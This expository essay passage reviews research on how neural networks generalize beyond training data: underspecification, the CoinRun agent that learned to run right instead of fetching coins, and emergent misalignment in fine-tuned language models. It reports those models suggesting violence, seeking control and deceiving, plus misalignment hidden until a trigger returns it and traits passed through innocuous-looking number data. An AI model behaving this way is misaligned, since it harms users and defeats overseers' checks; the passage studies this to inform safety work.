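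Later work suggests that distance from the training data predicts errors better than whether a point lies inside the data's convex hull. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) examined the smaller space that a network's features occupy and found that most test images fell inside the training data's hull there. In cases with more dimensions, some test images fell outside, but hull membership did not predict errors well. Accuracy fell with distance from the training data both inside and outside the hull. For CIFAR-10 pixels, *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that the extent of extrapolation is about 27% of the hull's diameter, and argues that nearby training data still constrain the classifier in that region.

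The hull of the training data remains useful when there are few input variables. In *Data-driven Approach for Interpolation of Sparse Data* (2025), physicists restrict a Gaussian process to the hull of their measurements because the model performs poorly outside that region. For models of atoms with many input variables, *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) warns that testing whether a point lies inside the hull would classify most points as outside the distribution.

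Other definitions draw finer distinctions. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) reserves "extrapolation" for points outside the hull that still lie in the flat space spanned by the data, and calls anything beyond that space hyperpolation. If x₂ is zero in all the training data, predicting at x₂ = 10 is hyperpolation, since the data contain no information about the effect of x₂. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) defines extrapolation by the training distribution, but adds that the sample matters too, because estimation is also difficult where the distribution produces few points. It describes a method by Buriticá and Engelke that controls the relative error beyond the largest observations, up to a limit that depends on the sample size.

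For high-dimensional data, it makes more sense to define extrapolation by the training distribution and the distance from the training examples than by their convex hull. That distance depends on how the model represents its inputs. For example, π/2 and 5π/2 are more than 6 apart, but they have the same sine and cosine, so a model that receives only those two features makes the same prediction for both.

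## Predicting how large trained models behave in new situations

It is hard to tell whether new photographs, text or agent actions resemble the training data in the ways that matter, so developers rely on test scores. But many functions can have the same score, and small details of training can determine which one a network learns.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-back data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They then tested the copies on distorted photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar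 objects in unusual settings. They did the same with 30 copies of a larger network that had already trained on a much bigger collection of images.

| Test images | ResNet-50, average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies | Larger network, average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points | 55.5% | 0.8 points |
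| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points | 46.2% | 1.9 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points | 52.0% | 0.5 points |

If accuracy follows a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 ResNets would typically differ by about 11 percentage points on pixelated images but only half a point on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs only weakly predicted its accuracy on distorted ones. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease likewise varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set.

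Underspecification explains the differences between copies, but not the much larger drop they share. Every ResNet's accuracy fell by roughly 50 points or more on pixelated images. Similar average accuracy can also hide differences between copies. On ObjectNet, the copies had nearly equal scores, but two of them typically disagreed on 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

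*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that networks with different seeds, sizes and architectures often represent their inputs similarly, and that the similarity grows with size and performance. In one study, image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. However, the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Similar representations also don't guarantee similar behaviour. Although the 30 larger networks in the table started from the same pretrained weights, they still varied far more on images with altered contrast than on ordinary ones.

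### An agent that learned the wrong goal

An agent can also keep its skills in a new situation but use them for the wrong purpose. In a well-known case described in 2022, Langosco and others trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that its actions earn more reward. The agent runs and jumps through randomly generated levels and earns a reward when it reaches a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right.

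In every training level, running to the right earned the agent the same reward as fetching the coin. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Testing the agent on any number of new levels with the coin in its usual place would not have revealed the problem.

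The word "goal" describes what the agent's behaviour tends to achieve. The network need not represent an explicit aim, because learned reactions that usually move the agent to the right would produce the same result. A preference for simple functions may have contributed, since always moving in one direction is a simpler rule than recognising a coin and planning a route to it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

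Language models first learn to predict a very large body of text. Developers then often fine-tune them, training them further on a small set of examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

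According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not occur when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational. The educational examples are the more informative control, because the model still learned to write insecure code from them. The original examples contained only requests for code, so at least two functions fit them equally well, one that writes insecure code when asked for code and one that harms the user whatever the request. The model trained on them learned something between the two.

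Fine-tuning on data that seems harmless can make a model give extreme answers to questions on other topics. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on right-leaning answers to 200 economics questions, written in dry academic prose. They then asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?" The fine-tuned model gave extreme answers 28% of the time, and the original model never did. A model fine-tuned on 100 answers about music from a conservative country-music fan gave extreme answers 51% of the time.

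Several controls help show what caused the change. Left-leaning answers to the same economics questions moved the model's views to the left on most topics. Opinions on neutral subjects such as jigsaw puzzles barely moved, and scores on a test of school mathematics stayed within one percentage point. Measuring the model's views with multiple-choice questions showed the same pattern, so the result did not depend on the language model that graded the written answers. However, even balanced answers on economics moved the model's views somewhat to the right.

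Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt without changing its weights, and its views shifted in the same direction, but less. The model must therefore already have linked these economic opinions with opinions on other subjects, probably because people who write about both tend to combine them. The inductive bias in fine-tuning comes partly from this earlier training data, as well as from the architecture and training method.

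It is less clear that the model adopted a consistent political identity. On 85 prompts designed to draw out hard-left views, the right-leaning economics model scored 0.31 on a 0-to-1 extremity scale, up from 0.11 before fine-tuning. On a similar set of hard-right prompts, it scored 0.28, up from 0.09. Fine-tuning may also have made the model more likely to go along with leading questions. The eight open questions avoid this problem, but they are a small sample.

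### How well the effect replicates

Domingues and colleagues ran a broader test with eight open-weight models and 13 training data sets. They used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and excluded items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the 13 data sets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, which is strong evidence that the content of the answers, rather than fine-tuning itself, causes the effect.

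They also found that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. Similarly, in earlier work, models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice gave directly harmful recommendations. The label "broadly misaligned" therefore covers several different functions. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each data set, so some of the differences between models could be due to the random seed.

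Surface features of the training data, such as answer length, can also affect the outcome. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B by training it on risky financial advice. They then trained it on safe advice, and about 40 examples seemed to restore its good behaviour, which lasted even after another round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and a second round of risky advice could misalign the model again.

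Mixing in ordinary data may sometimes prevent the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained two models on each of three kinds of bad advice, mixed with ordinary chat data. Only one of the six resulting models was clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18% ± 8 points. The paper credits the chat data, which is plausible because a function that harms the user everywhere would fit good answers to ordinary questions poorly. However, Graham and colleagues found that the ideological shift they studied survived mixing with generic data, perhaps because generic answers contain little about politics and so do less to counteract the shift. Domingues and colleagues also cite evidence that some countermeasures only hide misalignment, which returns when a prompt contains the right trigger.

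In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find a model that fit the narrow training data about as well or better but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning rarely finds such a solution, though one may exist. They also found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

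People cannot always see the relevant pattern by reading the training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports an experiment in which a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence that contained a number with negative associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned.

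### When training may prefer a simpler solution

So far the unintended function has fitted the training data about as well as the intended one. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that training might produce an unintended function even when it fits the data worse. Developers try to align a model (make it do what people want) mainly by choosing its training data. The data shape the network's internal structure, which determines how it behaves in new situations. If several structures can achieve a low loss, good data and a good test score do not guarantee the intended behaviour.

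The argument uses the free-energy formula from singular learning theory, in which a Bayesian posterior can give more probability to a simpler solution with a higher loss until there are enough data. Suppose a shortcut has a learning coefficient (the theory's measure of complexity) 50 lower than the intended solution's. The two make the same predictions except on a small share of the training examples, each of which adds 1 to the shortcut's loss. The table shows how much data is needed before the intended solution becomes more probable, ignoring the formula's smaller terms.

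| Share of examples on which the shortcut fails | Training examples needed | Number on which the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,170 | 417 |
| 1% | 54,500 | 545 |
| 0.1% | 671,000 | 671 |
| None | No amount is enough | 0 |

The number of examples that expose the shortcut matters most. In the coin game, these would be levels where the coin is not at the far right. More levels of the usual kind would not help. Developers who suspect a particular shortcut can add a few hundred suitable examples, but otherwise they may never include any. This is a good reason to study what a network has learned as well as how well it performs.

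The calculation describes a Bayesian posterior, and gradient descent may behave differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to a 2025 study of small transformers by Carroll and others, in which training first approached a simple solution and later moved to a more complex one, as the theory suggests. In that study, though, the simple solution generalised and the complex one memorised the training data, so a preference for simplicity can favour the solution people want.

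The argument also depends on the unintended solution being simpler than the intended one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think this is likely because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a rough rule might satisfy most training examples. This is plausible, but they don't measure the two kinds of solution in a large model. Graham and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Soligo and others that a broad change of persona is easier for a model to learn than a narrow one. This supports the idea that simplicity matters in fine-tuning, but not the stronger claim that training will produce a simpler solution even when it fits the data worse.

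Developers may not need a theory, since fine-tuning and human feedback have turned text predictors into useful assistants without one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that steam engines also improved through trial and error, until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. The 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* cites a boiler explosion that killed ten people in Norwich in 1817. A parliamentary committee responded by recommending stronger materials, safety valves and pressure tests, decades before thermodynamics was complete. The history therefore supports practical precautions at least as much as it supports theory.

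Another objection is that large networks may be too complicated to understand. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer that researchers have already found interpretable structure inside large language models, but concede that the level of understanding needed for safety may be unattainable.

### What a theory of training predicts so far

Simon and colleagues are more optimistic about theory in general. They argue that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging, which would predict the course and results of training much as physics predicts motion. Their best evidence concerns a few measurable quantities:

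- **Average loss on new data from the training distribution.** Within a family of architectures, this falls as a power law in computation, data and network size. People can fit the law to small training runs and extend it to larger ones, but no theory can yet reliably derive the exponents in advance.
- **The sharpness of the loss.** This is the loss's greatest curvature in any direction. When gradient descent uses the whole training set at each step, sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stay there.
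- **Good training settings.** With the right scaling rules, the best learning rate for a narrow network is also nearly the best for a much wider one, so developers can tune the small network and save computation.
- **Some broad patterns in the weights and features.** For example, at the end of training, a classifier's last hidden layer tends to gather each category's examples tightly around their average.

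The curvature threshold of 2/η has much the same explanation as in the small network f = vw, where the error grew until the oscillations had shrunk the weights. Above this threshold, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the oscillations tend to push the weights back towards flatter regions.

Scaling laws predict a model's average loss on familiar kinds of data, not its behaviour in new situations. Networks with nearly the same average loss can still behave quite differently in new situations, as D'Amour's did. Simon and colleagues describe their approach as the farthest from "model psychology", the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals. None of their ten open problems directly concerns predictions outside the training distribution, but two could help indirectly: whether networks minimise some precise kind of complexity, and in what sense different networks learn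 the same representations.

Fine-tuning may be easier to predict than training from scratch. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay close to the fixed-kernel regime during fine-tuning. In that regime, the pretrained model's tangent kernel determines how much each training example changes the model's answers to other questions. Researchers could then estimate the side effects of a narrow data set before training on it. Zhang and colleagues' finding that a model's activity before fine-tuning helps predict its later behaviour is consistent with this idea but does not test it directly.

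### Why large models often transfer well

Researchers designed most of these experiments to look for failures, but large models often do well on tasks that are new to them. In D'Amour's 2020 experiment, the larger network did far better than ResNet-50 on both the distorted images and ObjectNet, by much more than the differences between seeds. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra data and how much from the network's size. A more recent example is TabPFN, which trains on artificial tables but predicts real ones well.

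When training data is broad, an input that seems to require extrapolation can be close to training examples. If the training inputs for the parabola ran from −20 to 20 instead of −3 to 3, even nearest-neighbour prediction would do well at x = 10. If the coin appeared all over the training levels, a new position would not be a problem for the agent. A question that nobody has asked before may closely resemble thousands that people have asked.

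A new case can also be a new combination of familiar parts. Suppose 20 yes-or-no conditions describe each situation, and each is equally likely to be true or false. A thousand training examples cover less than 0.1% of the roughly one million possible combinations, but any particular pair of values appears about 250 times, and any particular three about 125 times. If the right response depends on only two or three conditions at a time, and the model has learned which ones, then for almost every new situation it has trained on many examples with the same relevant values. If the response depends on all 20 conditions at once, as parity does, the training data provide almost no information about most new cases.

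Broad training does not remove the need for the right assumptions. For example, TimesFM continued a polynomial as if it were a sine wave. The broad training that helps a language model answer unfamiliar questions probably also led GPT-4.1 to associate views on economics with views on race.
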